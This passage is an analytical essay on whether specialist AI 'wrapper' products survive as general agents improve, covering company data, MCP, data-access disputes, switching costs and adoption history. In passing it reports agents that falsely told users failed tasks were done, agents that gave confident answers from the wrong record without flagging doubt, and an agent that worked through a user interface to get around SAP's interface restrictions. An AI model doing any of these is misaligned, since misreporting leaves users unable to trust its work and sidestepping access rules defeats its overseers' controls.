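In this example the seller's lead comes and goes, and shrinks from four points to two. The seller must also pay for training in every round. How well the seller does depends on open-weight models staying close behind the best closed ones, something no wrapper company controls.

Supporters of this approach say Sutton's argument backs them. Their engineers let the model learn from results instead of writing rules, and Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to win. The comparison with old chess programs does favour them, because a record of which answers solved a customer's problem can train any model, while a hand-written feature for judging rooks is useless to a new scoring method.

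But Sutton's general methods improve with computation, which anyone with money can buy. A wrapper's post-training also needs experience, which grows only with the number of customers. If the contract reviewer has 200 clients, doubling its budget for chips won't double the number of clauses its lawyers see. Large model makers have far more users, and the coding agents they sell produce the same kind of evidence that Cursor collects, such as whether a program passes its tests. A small company that post-trains this way follows Sutton's advice about how to build a system but is still at a disadvantage in scale.

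Usage data probably helps most where a model maker sees little of the work, or where there is a limit to how well the task can be done. For example, once a support model answers nearly every question that software can answer, a more intelligent model can add little. The remaining requests, such as a refund that needs a manager's approval, depend on the company's permission rather than the model's ability.

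## Private records and company knowledge

A better model can learn more contract law, but it can't learn that one manufacturer wants twelve months' liability from its suppliers unless someone provides that information. This is the strongest reply to the forecast that wrappers are temporary. Sutton's lesson is about methods of working things out, and more computation can't uncover a fact recorded only in one company's files.

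Suppose two companies ask a model the same question about the same clause, whether a cap of three months' fees is acceptable. One company's rules require twelve months and the other's require three, so the right answers differ. If the model can't see either company's rules, it receives identical text from both, so it can't be right more than half the time on average across the two, however well it reasons.

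The argument covers only facts that vary between companies, and a good model can guess the usual rule or ask. It also leaves open who supplies the missing fact. In the discussion of *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson*, a commenter called jbverschoor asked how an AI without the information differs from a person without it. The two hardly differ, since a newly hired lawyer doesn't know the twelve-month rule either and learns it from a colleague or a file. The manufacturer could give a general agent the rule in the same way.

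### A promise made on a call

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, who work at the software company Eon, built a test around facts of this kind (*Era by Eon*, 2026). Their program generates a fictional company with a customer database, a help desk and recorded sales calls. One question is how large a service credit (a discount for poor service) the fictional company owes a customer named Dovewood Analytics.

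The contract record shows a credit of zero. But on a call in August 2024, a salesperson promised Dovewood a credit of five percentage points for each month of the contract in which it had opened an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen points, starting from the first such month. The help desk shows urgent tickets in four months, the first in December 2023, and the contract ends in September 2024, so the correct credit is 15% for ten months. An agent that can open only the contract database will answer zero, and so will a more intelligent agent with the same access.

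Access alone wasn't enough. Every agent in the study could read every system, yet only 10 of 36 attempts at the Dovewood question succeeded. The model mattered a great deal. On the four questions that depended on a remark in a call, Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 12 of 12 attempts in one harness and 9 of 12 in another. Four of the six models each answered correctly in at most 6 of 24 attempts across the whole test.

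The hardest questions required the agent to choose between similar records, such as three renewal offers of which the customer had signed one. On two such questions, the agents gave one correct answer in 72 combined attempts. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on these than on any other question and never said they couldn't answer, which suggests that they found a plausible record and stopped. Gruenbaum and colleagues note that employees learn the facts needed to make such choices in their first weeks, and propose writing these facts down for agents to use. They tested only one fictional company and didn't measure how well a person would do.

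### How company facts reach a model

The contract reviewer gets its facts through connectors. Developers used to write one for each pairing of an AI product with a system, so ten products and twenty systems could require 200 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives both sides a common format. Each product and each system then has to support it only once, which takes 30 implementations instead of 200. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now hosts the standard. Dubach, a blogger who writes about business use of AI, puts downloads of MCP's developer kits at 97 million a month.

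With MCP, the lookup of the earlier supplier deal could go like this:

1. The owner of the contract database runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools. One might be "find agreements by supplier", with a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The AI product connects on the lawyer's behalf, and the server checks who she is.
3. The product adds the tool descriptions to the text the model receives, and the model asks for the agreements with this supplier.
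4. The server checks which agreements this lawyer may see, runs the search and returns the results, and the product's usual loop continues.

These steps are the same whether the product is a specialist contract reviewer or a general agent. But whoever runs the server decides which tools exist, who may use them and how often.

A large company has far more documents than a model can usefully read at once, so a retrieval system has to choose which ones to provide. One common method searches by words and by meaning, then combines the two rankings by giving each document the score 1/(60 + a) + 1/(60 + b), where a and b are its places in the two lists. A document ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) use this formula in *Decision Context* and point out that such a search can miss rules the agent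 needs. A rule such as "write USD next to amounts" has nothing in common with a question about a particular client, so the search won't find it.

An analyst can correct an agent all day and see it repeat the same mistakes the next morning. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system turns each correction into a short rule, records who gave it and when it applies, and shows it to the model at the relevant step. If people have given conflicting rules, the system follows the one from the person making the request. If that person gave none, it follows the majority's rule, and if there is no majority, it follows none of them. In 71 test scenarios, people corrected an agent's work on one company and the researchers then tested it on another. Agents followed the corrections 95% of the time with the rules, compared with 55% when the system only searched old logs and 12% to 15% with two memory products designed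 to store facts. The researchers designed both the system and the test, which probably improved the results.

The contract reviewer's most valuable memory may be of exceptions, such as the six-month deal. A record of how someone reached a decision is called a decision trace. According to *Agentic Context Management* (2026), most decisions leave no such record, the reasons people do write down are often justifications after the fact, and it is hard to tell when a later decision has replaced an earlier one. Suppose the finance director accepted six months only because the supplier had cut its price that year. If the database records the six months but not the reason, a model that reads it may offer the same concession again.

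### Company tasks with and without company knowledge

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tests agents on questions about 138,236 card payments. To answer most of the hard questions, an agent must know that an empty field in the fee table means a rule applies to every value. A model that reads the empty field as "unknown" writes a well-formed database query but gets the wrong number.

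Ye gave four models the same questions in four set-ups. In the most basic one, the agent saw only the names and structure of the tables. In another, it had tools for looking up definitions, but every definition was blank. The other two supplied the same knowledge, one as a complete manual pasted into the prompt and the other as definitions the agent could look up one at a time.

| Hard questions answered correctly | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
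|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookup tools, blank definitions | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Whole manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools, real definitions | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Filling in the blank definitions added 26 to 36 points for every model, including the strongest. The manual contained the same facts but helped much less, and did almost nothing for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 included every fee condition a question needed in 98% of its queries when it could look up the rule, but in only 4% when the rule was somewhere in the long prompt.

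Better models did make ready-made database views less valuable. Ye turned the definitions into views that answered 176 of the questions perfectly. Agents that had to build the same queries from the definitions scored 39 points lower with the weakest model, but only 5 points lower with GPT-5.6. Companies can therefore increasingly skip writing the queries, but someone still has to write down what an empty field means.

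The gains may not be typical. Of the 332 hard questions, 294 concerned fees, and the definitions gave no detectable advantage on the rest. Ye also had to reconstruct the answer key, which made the scores a few points too high. When the benchmark's own graders marked GLM's answers, it still scored much higher with the definitions, at 51.9% against 18.8%.

A company's rules are also often scattered. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the business software company SAP, 2026) describes an agent that handles invoices that don't match the order. A company might accept differences below €250 from preferred suppliers but send anything involving medical equipment to its compliance team, whatever the amount. The first rule might be in an operating procedure and the second in a purchasing policy, so an agent that searches the documents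 may find one and miss the other. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose a shared store with one rule per entry, each linked to its source, so that a company that lowers the €250 limit to €100 makes the change once for all its agents. Their evidence is a proof of concept for purchasing.

Other tests also find gains from company knowledge, but of very different sizes. On *EntSQL* (2026), a set of 1,066 questions about company databases, the best system averaged 6.8% without company documents, 15.9% with them, and 21.4% when experts had picked out the relevant passages, so most of the failures weren't caused by a missing document. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes a test on a database that engineers had already organised well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90.0% right by writing its own queries, and formal business definitions raised that only to 98.2%.

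*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports on agents that attempted 729 tasks on widely used business platforms, with and without the official documentation. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.8% of the time with the documentation and 72.7% without it. On GitLab, a platform for programmers, reading the documentation roughly doubled the cost without improving the results. The models had probably learned these platforms in training or could work them out by trying. A wrapper that mainly tells a model how popular software works is therefore vulnerable, unlike one that supplies a customer's own rules.

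### Who controls the way in

The customer usually owns these records, but they often sit in another company's software, and that company can restrict access to them. In May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, introduced terms that banned outside applications from exporting Slack data in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes of it, or using it in language models, according to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Slack also limited how fast many outside applications could read conversations, and said the changes would protect customers' data.

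McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Salesforce's ban on searching and storing Slack messages applied even where customers had given permission. The ban affected Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a firm's applications. Reuters reported that Glean could no longer index or store Slack data over the long term (Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025)). Glean could not regain that access by improving its product.

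A year later, in August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a plugin with 37 ready-made sales skills that works on a company's live customer records from inside Claude, a general agent. Nuñez (2026), in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, reports that salespeople can look up and change records without opening Salesforce. The same connections, through MCP and other interfaces, are meant for any agent. For a start-up whose main selling point was that it could read Salesforce, this removes much of C, the value of the context that the wrapper has and the general agent lacks.

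Salesforce then moved to charge for the access. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October that the company planned to make customers register outside agents, a step towards charging for each use. The Information's *How Salesforce’s Claude ‘Tax’ Backfired With Customers* recounts that some customers' representatives asked why customers should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce. By early December, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), Salesforce was distinguishing two types of agent, and the more autonomous type used up paid credits on its MCP server. Such a fee makes a general agent more expensive, but an independent wrapper that needs the same records may have to pay it too, so Salesforce's own agents gain most.

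SAP, whose software runs many large companies' accounts and purchasing, took a similar line. Its April 2026 policy allows autonomous agents and large-scale data extraction only through routes that SAP endorses. SAP (2026) says customers may use any AI platform that connects through such a route, using open standards such as MCP, and that growing automated traffic threatens its systems' stability. SAP's chief executive said the company would provide the interfaces but had to slow them down when millions of calls arrived. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* says the policy separates owning data from controlling the path to it. The German-speaking users' association asked for clarification within two days (DSAG's *New SAP API Policy* (2026)). The research firm Forrester went further in *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise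 AI* (2026), urging technology chiefs to push back.

Petersson expects general agents to get around such barriers by using the same screens as employees. At a conference, Salesforce showed an agent doing this to enter suppliers into an SAP system on its own. Salesforce argued that the agent had used the ordinary user interface and so had not called SAP's protected interfaces. Experts disagreed about whether this broke the spirit of SAP's policy or fell into a grey area, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026). If software vendors can't stop agents from working through the ordinary interface, or customers won't let them, control of the protected interfaces will be worth less.

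### Exclusive and required

Petersson's one exception is exclusive control of a resource. The resource must be absolutely exclusive, and the product must be impossible without it. Most data that wrapper companies call proprietary fails at least one of these conditions.

A legal database is exclusive to its publisher, not to a start-up that licenses it, and Claude can already reach Thomson Reuters's services. The database also isn't always necessary, since ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy in the Vals AI test using ordinary web search. The publisher's edited commentary comes closer to being both exclusive and necessary, but it protects only the publisher.

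The manufacturer's own files easily pass the second half of the test, because nobody can review its contracts properly without the twelve-month rule. But the manufacturer can give the same files to a general agent as well as to the contract reviewer, and the wrapper may not even hold a copy. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes a system that learns what terms such as "net sales" mean at a particular company while the data stays in the company's own database. The seller of such a system accumulates the definitions and corrections, but a customer could insist on taking those when it leaves.

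Decision traces are the best candidate for a lasting advantage. When a lawyer deletes a comment, the contract reviewer records a decision that appears in no signed contract and that no rival saw. Dubach, building on an analysis by Glean's chief executive, argues that these records compound, because more use gives richer traces, which lead to better decisions and so to more use. But he also advises customers to treat this knowledge as their own portable property, which would end the seller's exclusive hold on it. The traces are also hardly necessary, since a general agent with access to ten years of signed contracts could infer much of what the manufacturer tolerates. It wouldn't, however, see the objections that the manufacturer's lawyers considered and dropped.

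The owners of systems of record come closer to passing the test than any wrapper does, as Slack's terms showed, but even they depend on customers who may export their data or leave. A wrapper that fails the test can still do business, though its advantage won't hold off a determined rival forever. A customer that would need three months to write down its rules for a general agent may still prefer a product that already has them.

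### When customer data compounds

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call improving a product with customer data "data-enabled learning". In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), they distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from learning within a user, where a customer's data improves the product only for that customer.

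The contract reviewer collects some knowledge that helps other customers and some that helps only the customer it came from. If 200 clients' lawyers keep accepting a warning about a certain indemnity clause, the seller can give that warning to client 201. This makes the product better for new customers, whose use improves it further. But the manufacturer's six-month exception is useless to anyone else, and a €250 invoice tolerance would be wrong at a company that allows €100. Such facts make the product more valuable to an existing customer without helping to win a new one. Sellers who expect this will compete hard for customers at the start, so some of the eventual gain goes to customers as early discounts. Confidentiality also limits how much a seller of legal products can pool, so more of the knowledge helps only the customer it came from.

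Even learning across users has diminishing returns in some products. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's preferences, so a maker with years of data has little advantage. More data stays valuable for systems that help drivers avoid crashes, because rare situations keep turning up and each improvement in accuracy matters.

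Suppose, with invented figures, that n corrections from customers make the contract reviewer worth 30 × (1 − e^(−n/500)) dollars more per user each month. The corrections add $19 for a newcomer with 500 of them, $26 for one with 1,000, and almost the full $30 for an established seller with 5,000. The established seller's tenfold lead in data over the first newcomer is worth $11, and its lead over the second is worth only $4.

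Data also goes out of date, and old data can be worse than none. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on software with incomplete documentation. They succeeded in 63% of tasks without stored experience and in all of them with valid experience. After the software changed, agents that relied on the old experience succeeded in 23% and told users that the failed tasks were done. Full documentation of the new version raised their success rate only to between 26% and 49%.

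A steady supply of new data therefore matters more than a large stock of old data. If the contract reviewer collects 100 corrections a month and 5% of its old corrections become invalid each month, it never has more than 2,000 useful ones. A rival that collects at the same rate reaches 1,000 in about 14 months, and by then the gap between the two products is worth about $3.50 per user. To keep a bigger lead, the seller needs more customers than its rival, not just an earlier start.

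A better model may also need fewer corrections to learn the same thing. If the next model needs only a fifth as many, the 500 in the formula becomes 100, and the newcomer with 500 corrections gets $29.80 of the $30.

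## Workflow integration, switching costs and responsibility

Once a general agent can read a company's records, the company still has to decide what the agent may do with them, who checks its work and who pays for its mistakes. The contract reviewer's access rights, margin comments and database entry all depend on those choices, and a customer who switches products has to make them again. If a better model could do most of the work of making these decisions, integration would protect wrappers no better than control code does.

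### A referral through a hospital

Workflow integration is easiest to see in a workplace with strict rules. Suppose a US hospital buys a product built on an AI model to handle referrals. When a family doctor sends a letter about a patient with heart trouble, the product reads it, picks a clinic, judges how urgent the case is and books an appointment.

Before the product can be used, the hospital has to set its permissions. The product works on behalf of a booking clerk, so it should open only the records the clerk may open, perhaps test results but not psychiatric notes. A model can speed up cleaning up old access rights, for instance by spotting a clerk who left in March and can still log in. But however good the model is, the hospital still has to decide whether clerks should see psychiatric notes.

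The hospital also decides which bookings need a nurse's approval. If 200 referrals arrive each day and a nurse spends three minutes on each, approvals take ten hours a day. A better model may justify sending the nurse only a quarter of them, which would take two and a half hours. But the hospital needs evidence from its own past cases before it relaxes the rule, and must gather it again when the model changes.

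Ordinary code keeps the audit trail, a record of which documents the product opened, which model it used, what it recommended and who approved the booking. US health privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient records. A better model doesn't remove the need for this record. An investigator needs to know what the product did, even if the model can write a convincing explanation of why it chose cardiology.

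A better model can do some of the error handling, but not all of it. It will misread fewer letters and may notice when a letter names the wrong patient. It can also draft a procedure for days when the booking system is down, but someone at the hospital still has to ring the patients.

Staff training gets shorter as products let clerks ask for what they want in plain English. Clerks still have to learn when to overrule the product, and each new model makes different mistakes.

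The hospital then has to negotiate a contract. US rules require a written agreement with any supplier that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf. The hospital will also want to settle whether the supplier may train models on the records, how quickly the supplier must report a leak, and how the hospital gets its data back when the contract ends. A model can save days by drafting and comparing clauses, but the two organisations still have to agree on the terms.

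Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. If the product marks a dangerous case as routine and the patient waits four months, the patient will complain to the hospital, which may then try to recover money from the seller. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management company Box, thinks this will remain true however much models improve. "You are not going to be able to blame Anthropic," he said in an interview summarised in Horses for Sources' *Stop treating enterprise AI like a Silicon Valley startup*.

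A seller can make responsibility part of its product by promising to pay for certain errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital handles 50,000 referrals a year and a covered error costs $2,000 on average. If the product gets one referral in 500 wrong, the promise costs the seller $200,000 a year. With a model that gets one in 2,500 wrong, it costs $40,000. The hospital still wants somebody to answer for the remaining 20 errors, but rivals can now make the same promise cheaply. A start-up's promise is also worth no more than the money or insurance behind it, so a large model maker could make a stronger one.

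### The price of leaving

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) says a switching cost arises when a customer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. The tested approval rule, the clerks' training and the signed agreement all fit this definition, as does the trouble of learning a new computer program or moving a bank account.

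Economists expect sellers to respond to switching costs with a bargain followed by a "rip-off". Suppose serving a customer costs c a year and leaving costs the customer s. In the second year the seller can charge up to c + s before the customer leaves. Rival sellers expect this and compete for the customer in the first year, pushing the price down to c − s. The customer pays 2c over the two years, the same as if leaving were free.

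With a cost of $300 and a switching cost of $120, the price is $180 in the first year and $420 in the second. This result depends on strong assumptions. Klemperer says switching costs usually raise prices and profits overall, but concedes that there is little convincing evidence outside theory and a few laboratory experiments.

In the same example, AI could cause a loss for a seller that counts on lock-in. If a new agent can copy settings and convert records, and this cuts the cost of leaving to $40 between the two years, the seller can charge only $340 in the second year. It then collects $520 in total for a service that cost $600 to provide. A wrapper company that used discounts to win customers would lose money this way even though its product worked as well as before.

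### New customers have nothing to leave

Switching costs protect sales a company has already made, as in the example with S, C and K, but they can also make it easier for a newcomer to win customers who haven't chosen yet. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain why in *Coordination and Lock-In*. A seller that has many locked-in customers and must charge everyone the same price would rather keep that price high than discount it for new customers. They call this the "fat-cat" effect. A newcomer can then sell profitably below the high price, so large market shares tend to shrink.

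The seller's choice of price can be written as a trade-off between this year and later ones:

V = π + δ·W(σ)

Here V is the total value of the business, π is this year's profit, σ is the number of customers at the end of the year, W is what those customers will be worth from next year on, and δ discounts future money to today's value. A higher price usually raises π but lowers σ. At the best price, charging one more dollar would add as much to this year's profit as it would take away from the future value of the customers, measured in today's money.

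If the seller comes to believe that a general agent will replace its product within two years, it expects each customer to be worth less in future, so its best price today goes up. It collects what it can from existing users and wins fewer new ones. The belief that wrappers are temporary could therefore help make them temporary.

Taking customers from an established seller is much harder. Those who leave most readily tend to be the least loyal, and so the least valuable. But a hospital can often start using a general agent without first leaving its current seller. If it already pays for one, staff can start giving the agent referrals while the old contract runs out.

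Farrell and Klemperer also discuss the cost of dealing with several suppliers at once, which leads customers to prefer a supplier with a full range and puts a newcomer with a single product at a disadvantage. A hospital needs another privacy agreement and security check for every extra supplier. This work protects a wrapper once the hospital has adopted it, but it also makes adoption harder and gives an advantage to a general agent that is already approved.

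### The slow departure from mainframes

Offices have faced a similar change before. By the late 1980s, networks of personal computers and servers promised to do the work of mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and bank accounts, and to be much easier to use. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed 12,545 large American computing sites from 1989 to 1994 to see which ones switched and when.

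Sites that used computers mainly for scientific calculation were the first to adopt servers. The slowest sites had built their own complicated systems around databases and communications, and their staff's jobs depended on those systems. At these sites, a typical increase in the share of software written in-house lengthened the wait before the first server by 10 to 15%. In simpler settings, the same increase made almost no difference.

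Those complicated organisations also had the most to gain, since their old systems were hard to use and change. Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute the delay to what they call "co-invention". A new general technology doesn't bring benefits until its users have invented new procedures, job descriptions and software to go with it, and inventing these is hardest where the work is most specific to one organisation.

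Their results on lock-in are less comforting for sellers. Sites with close ties to a mainframe maker such as IBM began to switch later but showed little sign of finishing later. The evidence on finishing is thinner, because most sites still had a mainframe in 1994. Specialised software from small independent firms did more to delay finishing, because those firms often found it didn't pay to rewrite a product for a small market. IBM rewrote its own main programs to run on other companies' machines.

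Coding agents can directly reduce the work of rewriting niche software. If a rewrite takes a week instead of a year, even a small market may justify it. Coding agents help less with redesigning jobs. Bresnahan (2025) argues in *Information technology use and economic growth* that users' inventions still lag behind the technology after decades of progress, and that this lag explains slow growth.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap among 1,719 people surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Among the 6% whose organisations gained most, nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. This correlation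 rests on 92 respondents who judged their own success, and companies that were already well run may find redesign easier.

### Mollick's garbage can

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, asks whether companies can skip the redesign. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), he describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found duplicated effort and whole processes whose results nobody used. One chief executive put his head on the table after a manager walked him through the map.

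In the "garbage can" model of organisations, problems, solutions and decision-makers are thrown together, and decisions often come about by accident. Companies usually assume they must sort out this mess before they can automate it. Mollick suggests they may only have to describe what a good sales report looks like, then train an agent on examples until it produces one, using whatever method it finds.

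Mollick compared two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent. The developers of Manus had put hundreds of lines of instructions around Anthropic's Claude, including directions for making a to-do list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning on final results. Mollick asked both for a graph of the strength of the best human and computer chess players over the years. ChatGPT agent found better sources, and when he asked for an Excel version, its file worked, while Manus's had errors. He said he didn't yet know which agent was better, but he expected ChatGPT agent to get better faster, because it needs only more chips and examples to improve.

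That is a single request for public information, and Mollick leaves the larger question open. Drew Breunig's reply, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), grants that the lesson is easy to believe. Breunig compares it to the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson's preference for discoveries that make people less important, which Tyson said reflected a track record rather than a bias. But Breunig is sceptical when Mollick applies the lesson to companies.

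There is good reason for scepticism in the hospital's case. A chess program may play any legal move and is judged only on the result, but an agent in a hospital must also follow rules on patient records while it works. If it books the right clinic after reading psychiatric notes it had no right to open, the hospital has a breach to report. Training an agent only on results would not discourage such breaches. The hospital can add a penalty for them, but it must first know its own rules, which is part of the mapping that Mollick hopes to avoid.

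Mollick's readers added that strange procedures sometimes have a purpose. One, who works with non-profit organisations, pointed out that a meeting with no visible output may hold a team together. Another cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence until they know why it is there.

### Levie's case for change management

Levie expects the hard work to remain. "We will have to adapt to how agents work," he told a conference in February, according to Fintool's *Box CEO Aaron Levie* (2026), an AI-written news report. He thinks programmers adopted agents quickly because code either runs or doesn't, and because they usually have access to all of it. In marketing or law, people have to judge the output, may have access to different files, and share much of the important information in meetings that nobody writes down.

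His example for contracts is a large company that wants an agent to spot renewals at risk, but may find that its contracts are spread across ten systems, half of which can't connect to modern software. Horses for Sources also describes a healthcare organisation that used agents to speed up referrals when the next specialist appointment was 18 months away. Patients gained nothing because the organisation was short of doctors. Agents clearly help Box customers that process 10 million medical records a year, but Levie says even these companies have to reorganise their work around the agents, according to MarketBeat.

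Similarly, according to Box's *AI-First Transformation*, the company now concentrates on 15 to 25 agents, and trains and supports the staff who use them, instead of making small improvements to a hundred.

Levie has an obvious interest here, since Box sells the kind of software that agents might replace. He joked at the conference that the audience could guess he would not call such software dead. Josh Bersin, a human resources industry analyst, has a similar interest. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, he calls the model a tiny part of any solution and says his company spent almost four years building Galileo, an AI product that runs mainly on Claude.

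Even if reorganising the work is the lasting job, wrapper companies won't necessarily be paid to do it. Horses for Sources expects years of work for consulting firms such as Accenture. A hospital could hire consultants to redesign its referrals around a general agent, and model makers have begun to send out their own engineers. In an interview summarised by Peregian Digital Hub, Levie accepts that model makers will absorb some uses, though he doubts they can provide support in every industry. A wrapper company's best claim to the work is its experience of doing the same redesign at many other hospitals.

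### Buying, building and cancelling

Surveys of whether companies buy or build software seem to contradict each other. Menlo Ventures found that companies bought 76% of their AI uses in 2025 rather than building them, up from 53% in 2024. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* describes the same shift towards bought applications. Both firms invest in companies that sell such applications. But in Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026), 56% of 830 people who choose their company's technology said they would rather build most applications themselves.

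The figures measure different things. Menlo counted AI uses, while Futurum asked about a preference that covers all software. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because coding agents could build it. Skipping one small feature counts the same as replacing a whole system, so the 32% could include a company that bought nine of every ten products it considered.

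Among regulated industries, the figure was 39% for hospitals, clinics and health insurers and 19% for other insurers, but each group had fewer than 50 respondents.

Companies that build their own software face problems that a better model doesn't solve. EY (2026), a consulting and accounting firm that sells advice on such problems, surveyed 534 senior American executives in April and May. Of those whose organisations invest in AI, 87% said they were using or testing programmes to build their own software with it, and 72% reported difficulties that slowed them down. Common complaints were software that staff set up without the IT department's knowledge (34%), compliance (33%) and security (32%). A hospital that builds its own referral tool also has no seller to share the blame if the tool fails.

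None of these surveys measured what it now costs to move from one product to another. Coding agents should help convert records and rewrite connectors, but help much less with retraining clerks or renegotiating the privacy agreement. In the earlier example, leaving cost $480 a user, or $20 a month over two years. If $160 of that was programming and an agent cut the programming cost by three-quarters, leaving would cost $360, and K would fall only to $15 a month.

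Customers' behaviour when they can cancel is better documented. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar used data from ChartMogul, which sells subscription-tracking software, to study about 200 companies with AI at the centre of their product. He measured gross revenue retention, the share of revenue from existing customers that remains after a year, excluding any extra they buy. The median rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September.

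| Price per month | Revenue kept after one year | At the same rate, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 5% |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 20% |
| Over $250 | 70% | 49% |

The expensive products kept customers about as well as ordinary business software. Poyar recommends selling to larger companies and embedding the product more deeply in their work, which would fit the theory. But expensive products also tend to come with annual contracts, which are associated with better retention, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the difference comes from integration.

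Consumer apps, which have almost no workflow integration, lose customers quickly. RevenueCat, which runs subscriptions for app makers, found that annual plans for AI apps kept 21.1% of subscribers after a year, compared with 30.7% for other apps. The best AI apps matched the 30.7%, but RevenueCat chose those apps by their retention.

Older software is also retaining customers somewhat less well. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that median gross retention among business software companies fell from 88% to 84% in 2025, so the median share of revenue lost from existing customers rose by a third. The figure comes from 342 companies, according to Ambassador's *AI made us efficient at everything except keeping customers*. The sample includes AI companies, so part of the fall may come from newer firms with less settled customers joining it.

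### Integration customers want and lock-in they resent

High retention may mean that customers like a product, or only that they find it too hard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish unavoidable switching costs, such as the time it takes to learn a new system, from those a seller creates through contracts or needless incompatibility. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly changed its razors so that other makers' blades wouldn't fit.

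The same feature can add to C, the value of context and integration, or to both C and K. The hospital wants an audit trail and would ask any supplier for one. If it can export the log in a common format, the log is part of C and helps the seller win new hospitals. If the log opens only in the seller's own product, it also adds to K, which keeps existing customers but gives a careful buyer a reason to go elsewhere.

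The consulting firm BCG warns executives of "cognitive lock-in", in which a company puts so much of its rules and reasoning into one AI system that it no longer dares to change the system. One symptom is staff who can't explain a decision without referring to the model's output. Like Dubach, BCG advises companies to keep control of such knowledge, including their permissions and audit rules.

Customers have other defences. Farrell and Klemperer mention buyers who pay to use two suppliers at once so that each has to compete, and American government agencies that pressed mainframe makers in the late 1970s to make their systems compatible with rivals'. A seller can also gain by making it easy to leave, because it has to start with a low price if it can't convince customers that it won't overcharge them later. If the wrapper's contract guarantees that the hospital can take its approval rules,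 logs and corrections when it leaves, the hospital has less reason to insist on a discount before it signs.

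## When model makers sell the application themselves

A hospital that can take its approval rules and logs with it can move to any supplier, including the company that made the model. Petersson forecasts that general agents will overtake vertical products, which could happen in two ways. A new model may be capable enough that a lawyer can give it a contract and get a review as good as a vertical product's. Or the model maker may build its own contract reviewer, with a checklist, a search tool and a button in the document system, and sell it to the same legal departments.

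Sutton's lesson helps to explain why a lawyer might stop needing a contract-review product, but not why a lawyer might switch from a start-up's product to a model maker's. The model maker's product contains as much control code and legal knowledge as the start-up's, and the model maker could release it even if models had stopped improving. A model that made the start-up's product unnecessary would make the model maker's unnecessary too.

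A seller can respond to better models by deleting old control code and concentrating on the customer's own records. If its supplier becomes a rival, it may instead need another supplier, a narrower market or the protection of competition law.

### Why model makers want to sell more than tokens

Model makers earn much of their revenue from inference, which means running models for customers for a fee. In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur doubt that this business can ever earn back what the industry is spending. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that in five years at a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines usually earn, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

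The argument for expecting thin margins on tokens rests on a result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two sellers offer identical tokens that cost each of them $4 per million to produce, and customers always buy the cheaper ones. If both charge $10 per million and customers want 100 million tokens in total, the sellers split the demand and each makes a profit of $300. A seller that cuts its price to $9.90 takes all the customers and makes $590. The rival then has the same reason to undercut, and so on until the price reaches $4 and neither makes a profit.

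Real markets usually escape this, because products differ or customers can't easily leave. Narayanan and Kapur think inference comes unusually close to the textbook conditions:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and public benchmarks let customers see this.
- They spend similar amounts to reach the same quality.
- Each can serve customers anywhere, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly.
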